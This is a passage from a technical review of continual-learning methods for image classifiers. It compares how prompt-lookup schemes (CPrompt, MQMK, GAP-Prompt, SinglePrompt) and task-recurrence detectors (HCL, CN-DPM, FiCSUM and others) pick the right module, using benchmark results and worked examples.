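If each class had its own key, a typical picture would have a similarity of 1 to the right key and 0.5 to any other. CPrompt, a method by Gao and colleagues, uses one key per class. Each task still has one prompt, which any of its class keys can retrieve. CPrompt also pushes the keys apart by training them to be unlike the queries of other classes. On StanfordCars split into ten tasks, 19.4% of pictures got the right prompt with one key per task and 39.8% with one per class, compared with about 10% for guessing.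 Most pictures still got the wrong prompt, presumably because the encoder represents all cars in much the same way.

Class keys help less when the tasks share classes, as the camera's seasons do. The fox class has one key for summer and another for winter, and they differ only in what the encoder retains of the background, which may be little. The two wardens' keys would be identical, because the query depends only on the picture. If a learner stores the second summer as a new task, its keys will be nearly identical to those from the first.

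### Queries that use the prompts

Lookup also fails when the frozen encoder does not represent the features that distinguish the tasks. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys*, let the stored prompts take part in the choice. Their method, MQMK, runs the picture through the encoder once with each task's prompt attached, which gives a separate query $Q_t$ for every task. It compares $Q_t$ only with the class keys of task $t$, and picks the task with the best single match:

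$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \; \max_j \; \cos(Q_t, k_{t,j}),$$

where $k_{t,j}$ is the key for class $j$ of task $t$.

The new queries work only with class keys. With one key per task, they lowered the matching rate on Split ImageNet-R from 45.2% to 36.2%. Training a prompt to classify spreads the classes of its task apart, so their average no longer resembles any of them. The matching rate rose to 57.8% when each task's 20 classes were split into 4 groups with one key each, to 68.8% with 10 groups, and to 78.0% with one key per class. With the ordinary query from the frozen encoder, class keys reached only 56.5%.

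| Matching rate on ten tasks | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, one key per task | 49.1% | 45.2% | 70.6% |
| CPrompt | 69.4% | 64.0% | 75.4% |
| MQMK | 82.3% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| MQMK with one averaged prompt | 86.2% | 75.4% | 76.7% |

Tu and colleagues attribute the high rates on DomainNet to differences in style among its photographs, sketches, paintings and other images. That is doubtful, because they took their division into tasks from Gao and colleagues, who deliberately mixed the styles within each task. DomainNet's classes also differ greatly in size, which may have made some tasks easier to match.

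MQMK in effect tries every module, as the confidence and likelihood methods do, and scores each one by its similarity to a key. This makes it slower than ordinary lookup when it runs the prompts one after another. With ten tasks on CIFAR-100, it took 73 milliseconds per picture this way, compared with 15 for ordinary lookup. Running the prompts in parallel took only 7, because the query pass also produces the features for classification, but this needs more memory for every added task. The version in the last row of the table averages all the prompts into one and uses it to compute a single query. It is about as fast as ordinary lookup, and on CIFAR-100 it matched more pictures than the full method.

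### What a wrong match costs

To measure the harm from wrong matches, Tu and colleagues used ordinary lookup, with one query and one key per task, on Split ImageNet-R. Only 45.15% of the test pictures retrieved their own task's prompt. Accuracy was 79.33% on these pictures and 62.06% on the others. They then replaced each wrong prompt with the right one, and accuracy on the mismatched pictures rose to 88.68%. The overall accuracies before and after the replacement are weighted averages:

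$$0.4515 \times 79.33 + 0.5485 \times 62.06 = 69.9$$

$$0.4515 \times 79.33 + 0.5485 \times 88.68 = 84.5$$

Perfect matching therefore adds 14.6 points. The right prompt improved accuracy on the mismatched pictures by almost 27 points, so the 17-point difference between matched and mismatched pictures understates the accuracy lost to mismatching.

After the replacement, the corrected pictures score 9 points higher than the ones that matched from the start. Both groups now have the right prompt, so the difference must come from which pictures are in each group. Tu and colleagues suggest that the mismatched pictures tend to come from tasks that are hard to identify but whose classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose there are two tasks of equal size. Lookup matches 80% of the pictures in task A, where accuracy with the right prompt is 75%, but only 20% in task B, where accuracy with the right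 prompt is 90%. The matched group then consists mostly of pictures from A and scores 78%, while the corrected group consists mostly of pictures from B and scores 87%.

The pattern reversed when MQMK chose among the same prompts. Pictures it matched to the right prompt scored 89.0%, while those it mismatched scored only 68.3% even when given the right prompt. An MQMK query comes from the network with the prompt attached, so pictures that are easy to match are also easy for this network to classify. Both selectors' results imply an accuracy of about 84.5% with perfect matching, as they should if only the grouping of the pictures has changed.

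The 84.5% with perfect matching is higher than the 79.3% that Tu and colleagues got by training on all the classes at once, so perfect matching must do more than restore what continual learning lost. A prompt trained on only 20 classes probably favours those classes when the network has to choose among 200, so the right prompt also gives the network information about the answer. The gain of 27 points measures the switch from a prompt that favours the wrong classes to one that favours the right ones, and a network with no task-specific prompt would probably fall somewhere in between.

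### Smaller losses from the same kind of lookup

Wang and colleagues had found a much smaller effect in a similar test of DualPrompt on the same benchmark. The matching rate was 55.8%, and accuracy rose from 68.1% to only 72.0% when they supplied the task identity. Gao and colleagues also compared lookup with supplying the task identity, using StanfordCars. Supplying the right prompt changes the outcome only for pictures that had the wrong one, so the overall gain divided by the share of mismatches is the average gain per mismatched picture.

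| Method and dataset | Matching rate | Accuracy with lookup | With the right prompt | Gain per mismatched picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, one key per task, ImageNet-R | 45.2% | 69.9% | 84.5% | 26.6 points |
| Tu and colleagues, MQMK, ImageNet-R | 78.0% | 78.8% | 84.5% | about 26 points |
| DualPrompt, ImageNet-R | 55.8% | 68.1% | 72.0% | 8.7 points |
| Gao and colleagues, one key per task, StanfordCars | 19.4% | 62.0% | 67.5% | 6.9 points |
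| Gao and colleagues, one key per class, StanfordCars | 39.8% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 6.4 points |

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why DualPrompt tolerates choosing the wrong prompt for a task. The shared prompt remains useful, and a wrong prompt chosen by similarity tends to come from a similar task. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why Tu and colleagues got a different result, since their system has a shared prompt of the same length in the same two layers and uses the same kind of lookup on the same dataset.

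Prompt size is a better explanation. DualPrompt stores 20 vectors per task in each of three layers, or 60 in all. Tu and colleagues' best setting, which appears to be the one in their test, has 80 vectors in each of ten layers, or 800. A larger prompt changes the network's behaviour more, so accuracy depends more on choosing the right one. Tu and colleagues found that making prompts longer and deeper raised accuracy with MQMK but lowered it with ordinary lookup. The two systems also differ in training details, so prompt size may not explain the whole difference.

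On StanfordCars, the similarity of the tasks probably also helps, because a prompt from another task still adapts the network to pictures of cars. This fits the earlier argument that a selector's mistakes do least harm when the tasks it confuses are alike. It would also help explain why the loss is only 5.5 points despite a matching rate of 19%.

Some forgetting remains even when the task is known. When DualPrompt was given the correct prompts, its accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.7 when it had to look them up. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the final classifier, which all tasks share and which becomes biased as new classes arrive.

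#### Mixing prompts instead of choosing one

A learner can also reduce the damage by making the lookup less decisive. Dang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GAP-Prompt*, use the lookup only to set a limit. If the best match is task $\hat t$, the prompt in layer $l$ is a weighted average of the prompts from task 1 up to task $\hat t$:

$$a_l(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\hat t} g_l^i(x)\, p_l^i}{\sum_{i=1}^{\hat t} g_l^i(x)}.$$

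Here $p_l^i$ is task $i$'s stored prompt for the layer, and $g_l^i(x)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that a small trained function computes from the picture. The learner drops any prompt whose weight is below 0.1. The average still includes the right prompt if the lookup picks a task later than the correct one, but not if it picks an earlier one.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
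| Matching rate | 55.8% | 44.7% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, right match | 94.4% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy, match too late | 82.9% | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, match too early | 83.5% | 66.4% | 81.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.2% | 78.7% | 87.3% |

On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the method retrieved the wrong task for more than half of the pictures, yet its overall accuracy was within one percentage point of the 88.0% reached by training on all the species together. On average, only about seven prompts per picture passed the cut-off, spread over eight layers, so the network may have relied little on task-specific prompts. Matching too early did more harm than matching too late on two of the three datasets, as expected from the design.

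Each row covers different pictures, so these differences don't measure how much a wrong match lowers accuracy. In Tu and colleagues' test, the same comparison understated the drop for ordinary lookup. It would have overstated the drop for MQMK, since the accuracies in the table above imply that its mismatched pictures scored about 43%, or 46 points below the matched ones. Dang and colleagues' results show that the answer is often right despite a wrong match, but not how much accuracy better matching would add.

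### Training the classifier to expect wrong prompts

Gao and colleagues trained the classifier more directly to tolerate a wrong prompt. In ordinary training, a new task's classifier is trained only on images processed with that task's prompt. At test time it often receives images processed with another prompt, so its inputs are unlike its training data. Their method, CPrompt, removes this mismatch by drawing a prompt at random from all those stored so far at each training step. The classifier has to label the image correctly whichever prompt is used, so it learns to rely on features that persist when the prompt changes.

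Random drawing would leave the new prompt undertrained, because by the tenth task it would be drawn only a tenth of the time. An extra classifier therefore trains it at every step. Without this extra training, accuracy on StanfordCars fell from 66.8% to 60.3%. Using the main classifier for the extra training gave 64.2%, because that classifier became biased towards the new prompt and lost some of its tolerance.

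To test this, Gao and colleagues gave every picture from tasks 2 to 10 the prompt from task 1, which was always wrong. Accuracy was 48.8% without the prompt training and 59.8% with it. However, the training prepares for this kind of error. The classifier for task 2 was trained with the prompts of tasks 1 and 2, but not with those of tasks 3 to 10, which did not exist yet. The training therefore gives much less protection when a picture from an early task retrieves a late prompt. GAP-Prompt has the opposite weakness, because its design protects best against retrieving a prompt from a later task than the picture's own.

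On StanfordCars, reducing the harm from matching errors improved accuracy more than reducing their number. A basic version scored 62.0%. Training with random prompts added 3.2 points to this, while class keys, which doubled the matching rate, added 1.7. Class keys added only 0.4 points when combined with random prompts and a correction for biased classifiers, but they still added 1.7 when Gao and colleagues divided the cars into 20 tasks.

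The drawback of this tolerance is that if a classifier gives the same answer with every prompt, the prompts contribute nothing specific to their tasks, and the learner might as well store only one.

### Random selection and a single prompt

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, tested this directly. The learner saw each training image only once and received no information about where tasks began or ended. They divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks with blurred boundaries. Half the classes each appeared in only one task. The other half also had a main task, but a tenth of their images were scattered at random over the whole stream, so these classes kept returning in small numbers.

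All three versions in the table have the same shared prompts in the first two layers and differ in the next three. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about two points.

| Prompts per layer | Selection | Average accuracy during the stream | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | By similarity to learned keys | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| Ten | Random | 79.8% | 81.9% |
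| One | None | 81.1% | 82.4% |

Learned selection was no better than random selection, and a single prompt did at least as well as ten while using about a quarter of the trainable parameters. The differences are too small to show that a single prompt is better.

Tu and colleagues did gain 27 points on mismatched pictures by substituting the right prompt, but each prompt in their system had been trained on one known task, so there was a right prompt to find. Without task identities, the learner also uses the lookup to decide which prompt to train, and early errors affect everything that follows. If no prompt specialises, choosing well among them cannot help much. Park and colleagues examined three such methods, including L2P, and found that pictures of the same class often retrieved different prompts and that one method hardly ever chose some of its prompts.

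The random version had no keys to train, which implies that it chose prompts at random during training too. Every prompt then trained on a sample of the whole stream, and the classifier learned to work with all of them, much as in CPrompt. The ten prompts were therefore close to interchangeable, so random selection did not mean giving pictures the wrong specialised prompt. Each prompt also received only about 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, once each, while the single prompt received them all.

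The choice of dataset probably matters as well. Park and colleagues ran this comparison only on CIFAR-100, and in Dang and colleagues' results, wrongly matched pictures trailed correctly matched ones by much more on ImageNet-R than on CIFAR-100. Offline learners can also go over each task many times, which gives them more opportunity to train specialised prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, DualPrompt scored 63.9% with only its shared prompts and 68.1% with the task prompts added, even though the lookup chose the wrong task prompt 44% of the time. Offline training with known tasks gives the prompts something to specialise in, but it doesn't make ordinary lookup reliable. Park and colleagues found that DualPrompt, which receives task identities in training, correctly matched fewer than half of the pictures on CIFAR-100, close to the 49% that Tu and colleagues measured for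 the same kind of lookup.

#### Improving the classifier instead

Park and colleagues then built SinglePrompt, a method that uses one prompt per layer. Its final accuracy on the CIFAR-100 stream was 87.5%, compared with 81.0% for MISA, the best earlier method, which selects among prompts. Most of that gain comes from the classifier. An ordinary linear classifier gives higher scores to classes with longer weight vectors, and classes learned early in the stream tend to have shorter ones. SinglePrompt scores classes by cosine similarity, which ignores length. With a linear classifier instead, its final accuracy was 82.4%, little better than MISA's. SinglePrompt also leaves classes absent from the current batch out of the training loss, so their stored vectors stay unchanged. Accuracy fell to 51.8% without this step, but MISA uses it too, so it does not explain the difference between the two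 methods.

Prompt selection does not seem to become more useful when tasks are more distinct. When Park and colleagues varied the share of classes confined to a single task from none to all, SinglePrompt stayed about 6 points ahead of MISA at both extremes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of one prompt with ten, because SinglePrompt's better classifier could hide a benefit from selection.

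Some offline evidence also supports using a single prompt. Dang and colleagues list results for OVOR, which uses one prompt for all tasks and trains its classifier with artificial outliers. It scored 76.1% on ImageNet-R, well above DualPrompt's 68.1% and close to CPrompt's 77.1%. On the bird dataset it scored 78.1%, ahead of both. GAP-Prompt beat OVOR on all three datasets, by 9 points on the birds, although its lookup matched fewer than half of the pictures there. Stored prompts can therefore still be useful when the matching rate is low, but a low rate makes ordinary lookup hard to justify unless it beats a single prompt with an equally good classifier.

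## Recognising during training that a task has returned

A lookup at test time can find the right module only if the learner trained that module on the right data. Without the task identities that DualPrompt receives in training, the forest camera's learner has to decide for each new batch of labelled pictures whether the current season is continuing, an earlier one has returned, or a new one has begun. It can mistake a new task for an old one (a false match) and train a stored module on another task's data, or mistake a returning task for a new one (a false new task) and learn it again from scratch.

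To recognise a returning task, many methods first check whether the data has changed, and compare it with the stored tasks only if it has.

### Detecting a change

A jump in the model's error is the obvious sign of a new task, but the error of a model in training also moves while the task stays the same. Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, avoid this problem by saving a copy of the weights and using it, 100 batches later, to score every batch since. The copy has not trained on any of those batches, so its scores should scatter around a steady level for as long as the task continues. For each point $\tau$ at which the task might have changed, the learner computes

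$$Z_\tau = 100\log S_{\text{all}} - n_1\log S_{\text{before}} - n_2\log S_{\text{after}},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the scores in each stretch, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of batches before and after $\tau$. If the average score jumps at $\tau$, the variance of all 100 scores together is larger than the variance within either stretch, which makes $Z_\tau$ large. The learner declares a change if the largest $Z_\tau$ exceeds a threshold.

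If a change halfway through the window moves the average score by two standard deviations, $Z_\tau$ is about 69. If it moves the average by only one, $Z_\tau$ is about 22. A threshold of 14.3 gives a false alarm in 1% of windows without a change, and a threshold of 24.7 gives one in 0.01%. The smaller change would usually exceed the threshold of 14.3 but often miss the threshold of 24.7.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of tests. Titsias and colleagues therefore tighten the threshold with every test, which keeps the probability of any false alarm between two real changes below a chosen limit, however long the task lasts. This guarantee assumes that the scores are independent and Gaussian, which is more accurate with larger batches.

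The test needs at least 25 batches on each side of the change and runs every 50 batches, so it usually detects a change 25 to 75 batches late. Until the change is detected, the learner trains the old task's weights on the new task's data. To undo this, Titsias and colleagues suggest restoring the last copy of the weights saved before the change.

They also built streams in which neighbouring tasks are very similar. In one, the learner tells 0s from 1s, then 2s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, so only one digit changes each time. The table gives results on this stream with batches of ten images. The Bayesian method in the first four rows estimates the probability that a change has just happened and raises an alarm when this probability exceeds a cut-off.

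| Method | Alarms that were real changes | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, cut-off 0.3 | 47% | 74% |
| Bayesian, cut-off 0.4 | 52% | 64% |
| Bayesian, cut-off 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| Bayesian, cut-off 0.6 | 73% | 51% |
| Saved copies of the weights | 95% | 74% |

Raising the cut-off removes false alarms but misses more real changes. The method with saved copies does at least as well on both counts as any of these cut-offs, so improving the score can help more than adjusting the cut-off. Larger batches also help. In a harder stream of photographs, where each task has five classes and shares four of them with the previous task, this method detected 24% of the changes with batches of 10 images, 82% with batches of 20 and 99% with batches of 50.

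Titsias and colleagues assume that tasks never return, so their method adds a new output layer whenever it detects a task change. To recognise a returning task, such as a second summer, the learner also has to compare the new data with what it stored from earlier tasks.

### Comparing the new data with each stored task

Kirichenko, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021), in *Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models*, add this comparison. Their method, HCL, uses an invertible network, as Xing and Yau's does, and gives each class in each task its own Gaussian in the space that the network maps pictures to. For each batch of 32 labelled pictures, HCL goes through these steps:

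1. It computes a score $S$, the log-likelihood of the pictures under the current task, given their labels.
2. It compares $S$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores over the last 100 batches. If $|S - \mu| \le \lambda\sigma$, with $\lambda = 5$, the current task continues.
3. If $S$ is outside this range, HCL declares a change and scores the same batch under every stored task.
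4. If the new score is within $\lambda$ standard deviations of a stored task's own mean, HCL switches back to that task.
5. If no stored task fits, HCL starts a new task and places a new Gaussian for each class at a random position.

Suppose winter batches have scored about −110 under the winter task, with a standard deviation of 5. The first green batch in June scores −180, far below the lower limit of −135, so HCL detects a change. The same batch scores −104 under the summer task, which is within that task's stored range of −120 to −80, so HCL switches back to the summer task.

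The range also has an upper limit because an unfamiliar picture can get a higher likelihood than a familiar one. Earlier work found that networks of this kind, after training on pictures of clothing, give handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. HCL detected the change between these two datasets in every run. For such cases, it splits the log-likelihood into two parts, one for the position of the mapped point and one for how much the network stretches the space around the picture, and requires the log-likelihood and both parts to be in range.

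The score also depends on the labels. If the second warden takes over from the first, the pictures stay the same, but the ones labelled "alarm" now show deer instead of foxes. Deer are improbable under the alarm class learned from the first warden, so HCL could detect the change during training.

#### Choosing the width of the range

$\lambda$ determines how often each kind of error happens. Suppose a stored task's scores are Gaussian, and a new task's scores under it have the same spread but a different mean. A batch from the returning task causes a false new task if its score falls outside the range, and a batch from the new task causes a false match if its score falls inside.

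| Range accepted ($\lambda$) | False new task | False match, means 2 s.d. apart | 4 s.d. apart | 8 s.d. apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 16% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 84% | 16% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 99.9% | 84% | 0.1% |

Almost any threshold works when the tasks are eight standard deviations apart, but none works when they are only two apart. If the images are independent, averaging over four times as many doubles the distance, which moves the learner one column to the right.

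A false match also becomes more likely as the learner stores more tasks, because the new data can fall inside any of their ranges. If a new task has a 2.3% chance of falsely matching each of 20 stored tasks, and the errors are independent, it will match at least one of them 37% of the time.

HCL uses the same $\lambda$ both to detect a change and to accept a stored task. Raising it makes HCL slower to leave the current task and quicker to accept an old one, both of which reduce the number of new tasks. A value as high as 5 suits tasks that are very different, but it would tend to make HCL merge similar tasks or miss the change between them.

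#### One returning task

Kirichenko and colleagues tested recurrence on a single sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks: airplanes or cars, birds or cats, deer or dogs, airplanes or cars again, then frogs or horses. Two versions of HCL, which differ in how they prevent forgetting, both recognised that the airplanes-or-cars task had returned. Their final average accuracies were 95.1% and 91.3%.

This was an easy case. The sequence had one return and was run three times, and the returning task was the only one with vehicles instead of animals. HCL also received features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which probably separate vehicles from animals well. The result shows that the procedure works when tasks are very different, but is little guide to how well it would handle two similar summers.

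HCL detected every real change in the main benchmarks. For three combinations of version and dataset, it also detected one false change in one of three runs. These false alarms are more likely to come from scores drifting while the network trains than from chance. If scores were Gaussian around a known, steady mean, a batch would land more than five standard deviations away about once in 1.7 million batches, and a CIFAR-10 run has only about 23,000. After a false alarm, HCL used two sets of Gaussians for the same task. Kirichenko and colleagues report no significant harm to final accuracy, although they merged the duplicate tasks by hand before computing one of their measures.

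Forgetting can also stop HCL from recognising a returning task. HCL uses one network for all tasks, so training on winter can push the scores of summer pictures out of summer's stored range. To counter this, HCL generates pictures of old tasks from a saved copy of itself. Its better version then trains the current network to map those pictures to the same points as before.

### Dirichlet process mixtures

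A Dirichlet process mixture makes the whole decision with Bayes' rule, without a separate test for change. If the learner has assigned $N_k$ batches to task $k$ and $N$ in total, the prior probabilities for the next batch are

$$p(\text{task } k) = \frac{N_k}{N + \alpha}, \qquad p(\text{new task}) = \frac{\alpha}{N + \alpha}.$$

Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after a story in which each new guest prefers the fuller tables. A larger $\alpha$ makes new tasks more likely.

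Suppose the camera has seen 10 batches from summer, 5 from autumn and 5 from winter, and $\alpha = 1$. The next batch comes from the start of the second autumn, when most of the leaves are still green. Autumn explains it best, and summer explains it 60% as well.

| Task | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior weight × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 10/21 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 53% |
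| Autumn | 5/21 | 1 | 5.0 | 44% |
| Winter | 5/21 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| New task | 1/21 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% |

The learner wrongly picks summer because it has seen summer twice as often as autumn. If it had waited for a second batch like this one and judged both together, the likelihood for summer would have been 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and autumn would have scored higher, 5 to 3.6. If it assigns each batch as it arrives, the mistake can reinforce itself, because summer's count rises to 11 and its module trains on autumn pictures, which makes the next autumn batch more probable under summer.

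A truly new task is at an even greater disadvantage. To be chosen over summer here, it has to explain the batch more than ten times as well. After 1,000 batches with $\alpha = 1$, its prior is only 1 in 1,001. A prior that shrinks like this is reasonable if new conditions become rarer as the camera gets older, but less so if the camera might be moved to another forest.

The prior also does not depend on the order in which tasks appeared, so the current task gets no more weight than any other old task. After five winter batches in a row, winter still has the same prior as autumn, although the season a camera records today is usually the same as yesterday's.

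#### How probable is the data under a task nobody has seen?

Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood for the new task, but the learner has no model trained on that task to compute it. In *Toward Sustainable Continual Learning*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2022) report that two obvious solutions failed in their early experiments. If the learner trains a new model on the incoming data and then scores the same data with it, it almost always judges the task to be new. If it uses a general pretrained model instead, it almost never does, because that model fits complicated images much worse than any stored task's model does.

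In *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020) score the new task with an untrained network and adjust $\alpha$ to compensate. Their method, CN-DPM, gives each task a module containing a classifier and a generative network that estimates how probable an image is under that task. For each training example, it scores each module by multiplying the amount of data the module has received by the probability of the image and the probability of the label. It then trains the existing modules on the example in proportion to their scores.

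If a new task is the most likely source of the example, CN-DPM puts the example in a short-term memory instead. A network trained on a single picture would overfit, so CN-DPM waits until this memory holds 500 or 1,000 examples, then pauses the stream and trains a new module on them. This assumes the examples all come from the same new task, which is plausible for a camera feed but not for shuffled data.

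CN-DPM received no task identities, but Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that it would create as many modules as each benchmark had tasks (2, 5 or 20). The experiments therefore don't show that it can find the number of tasks by itself, and a user with an unlabelled stream would not know this number. Each task also appeared only once, so the experiments didn't test whether CN-DPM recognises a task that returns.

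Its classifiers worked well and hardly forgot anything. The weak point was choosing among them at test time.

| | Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy just after its task | 88.2% | 55.4% |
| Classifier accuracy at the end | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Matching rate | 48.2% | 31.1% |

Labels are available during training, which should make assignment easier than this. But Lee and colleagues found that the label has almost no effect unless they rescale its contribution, because the probability of an image varies over a much wider range than the probability of a label. Without rescaling, CN-DPM would probably put both wardens' pictures into one module, since only the labels differ.

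*Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) partly avoids the problem of scoring a new task. The learner receives a stream of small learning problems, each with a few examples, and groups those that benefit from the same starting weights. Before comparing how well the groups fit a problem, it trains every candidate group, old or new, for the same few steps on the problem's examples, so the new group is not at the disadvantage of being completely untrained.

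In one experiment the problems were polynomials for 4,000 steps, then sine waves for 3,000, then sawtooth waves. The method opened one new group at the first change and another shortly after the second. For a stream of images with changing artistic filters, Jerfel and colleagues also tried a version that waits after opening each group, so that it doesn't open too many. Setting the waiting period requires some knowledge of how long each phase lasts. No earlier kind of problem came back during training, so these experiments tested only the detection of new tasks.

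### Fingerprints of inputs and errors

Data-stream researchers often recognise a returning task from a few summary numbers instead of a full model of its inputs. Some methods track the inputs, such as the average brightness of the pictures, so they miss changes that affect only the labels. Others track the classifier's error rate, but two very different classifiers can have the same error rate on a short stretch of data.

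*Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines both kinds of evidence in a method called FiCSUM. For each window of 75 labelled examples, FiCSUM makes a separate list of each input feature's values, the correct labels, the classifier's answers, its errors and the gaps between errors. It summarises each list with 13 numbers, including the mean, the spread and the correlation between neighbouring values. Ten input features give 14 lists, so the fingerprint has 182 numbers.

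FiCSUM compares fingerprints by cosine similarity. It gives more weight to numbers that are stable within a task and differ between tasks, and it updates these weights throughout the stream. When the similarity to the current task's fingerprint changes sharply, FiCSUM runs every stored classifier on the latest window and makes a new fingerprint for each one. A stored task counts as a possible return if the similarity between its new and stored fingerprints is within two standard deviations of its usual value. FiCSUM picks the most similar of these tasks, or starts a new task if there are none.

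At that moment, the window often still contains data from before the change, so a returning task may not match its stored version yet. FiCSUM therefore repeats the comparison 75 examples later. If it finds a match, it switches to the stored task and deletes the new one it had just created. The other methods described here could use the same correction to mistake returning tasks for new ones less often.

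#### Measuring how well a learner tracks returning tasks

Halstead and colleagues measure tracking with a score called C-F1. For a true task $C$ and a stored module $M$, precision $P$ is the share of $M$'s active time during which $C$ was the true task, and recall $R$ is the share of $C$'s time during which $M$ was active. The score for the pair is

$$F1_{CM} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

C-F1 penalises both splitting one task across several modules and merging several tasks into one module. It takes the F1 score of the best module for each task and averages these scores over all tasks. A learner that opens a new module for each of nine equally long summers has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/9, so it scores 0.2. A learner that uses one module for six equally common tasks has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so it scores 0.29.

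Halstead and colleagues used 11 datasets in which every task appeared nine times. The table shows how often the classifier was right on four of them, as measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Dataset | What mainly changes | C-F1: error rate only | Inputs only | FiCSUM | Kappa: error rate only | Inputs only | FiCSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | Rule | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
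| RTREE-U | Inputs | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| HPLANE-U | Inputs | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| UCI-Wine | Inputs | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

FiCSUM avoids the worst failures of the other two, though it is not always the best. On HPLANE-U, tracking the error rate alone identified tasks poorly, but the classifier's answers were still almost as good. On STAGGER, where the rule changes, identifying tasks poorly made the answers much worse. This agrees with the earlier argument that mistaking one task for another matters most when their rules conflict.

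A method could also predict well without tracking tasks well. Adaptive random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that keeps updating and does not try to recognise returning tasks. In a further comparison, it had the highest kappa on seven of nine datasets, although its C-F1 was no better than that of a single module used for everything. FiCSUM used one classifier at a time instead of an ensemble, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of recognising returning tasks.

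The real-world datasets were too short to supply fresh data for nine appearances, so much of the data had already appeared when a task returned, which probably made the task easier to recognise. FiCSUM also needs the correct label straight after each example, but the camera's labels might arrive weeks later.

### Reusing a module when two tests agree

Wang and colleagues test recognition on many more task returns than the HCL study does. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, then divided each task's images in half and presented the resulting 40 tasks in random order. When a task returns, it contains new images of the same classes. The learner receives all the data for a task at once, but not the task's identity.

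Their method avoids having to score an unseen task by running two tests that can only choose among the stored ones:

- A generative model for each stored task scores the new images, and the learner picks the task under which they are most probable.
- Each stored task's feature extractor processes the new images, and the learner picks the one whose features fit the new labels best. It uses a formula that predicts how well a simple network could learn the labels from those features, so it does not have to train one.

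If both tests pick the same stored task, the learner reuses that task's feature extractor and trains only a new output layer. If the tests disagree, it treats the task as new. In one case, pictures of fish looked most like those in the stored task of whales and dolphins, probably because of the blue water, but another task's features fitted the labels better. The tests therefore disagreed, and the learner correctly started a new task.

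The method needs no threshold, but the two tests can agree by chance. If their choices among $k$ stored tasks were random and independent, they would agree $1/k$ of the time, or a third of the time with the three tasks the learner starts with. The tests are not in fact independent, because a stored task with similar images probably also has useful features.

| Dataset | Decisions | Correct | Missed a return | Reused the wrong task |
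|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 88.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 185 | 89.7% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 485 | 93.8% | 0.2% | 6.0% |

False matches were more common than missed returns on all three datasets, but they reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-100 the method scored 67.2%, compared with 68.3% when it always made the right decision. The learner freezes stored feature extractors, so a false match cannot damage the old task, and the new task still gets its own output layer. However, freezing also prevents the learner from improving the stored features with new data when it correctly recognises a returning task.

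Reuse mainly saves memory. On EMNIST, where each of ten tasks appeared ten times, the method needed 109 megabytes, while training a separate network for each of the 100 appearances needed 4,530 megabytes. Accuracy was 96.3% with reuse and 97.4% with separate networks.

### How much time recognition saves

A learner that recognises a task can continue from where it stopped instead of starting over. Yoon (2026), in *Neural Subspace Reallocation*, measured this benefit with low-rank adapters on a frozen image network. After each task, the learner compresses the adapters and stores them in a bank with the output layer, a summary vector of the task's data and a record of which parts of the network were active. When a task arrives, the learner finds the most similar summary vector in the bank and restores everything stored with it.

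Yoon counted how many training batches it took to regain 97% of the original accuracy on a returning task, up to a limit of 15. With five tasks in a cycle, the average was 1.3 batches with the bank (standard deviation 1.3) and 13.3 without it (standard deviation 1.5). There were only three runs, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The comparison between ways of choosing which parts of the network to activate is much less clear. With three tasks that each appeared three times, a controller trained by reinforcement learning needed 3.3 batches and a round-robin rule, which takes the parts in turn, needed 4.1. The standard deviations were 2.4 and 1.1, so this is close to a tie. All the rules, including round-robin, shared the bank, so the experiment cannot compare learners with and without memory. Yoon nevertheless treats the result as evidence that rules without memory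 have to relearn returning tasks.

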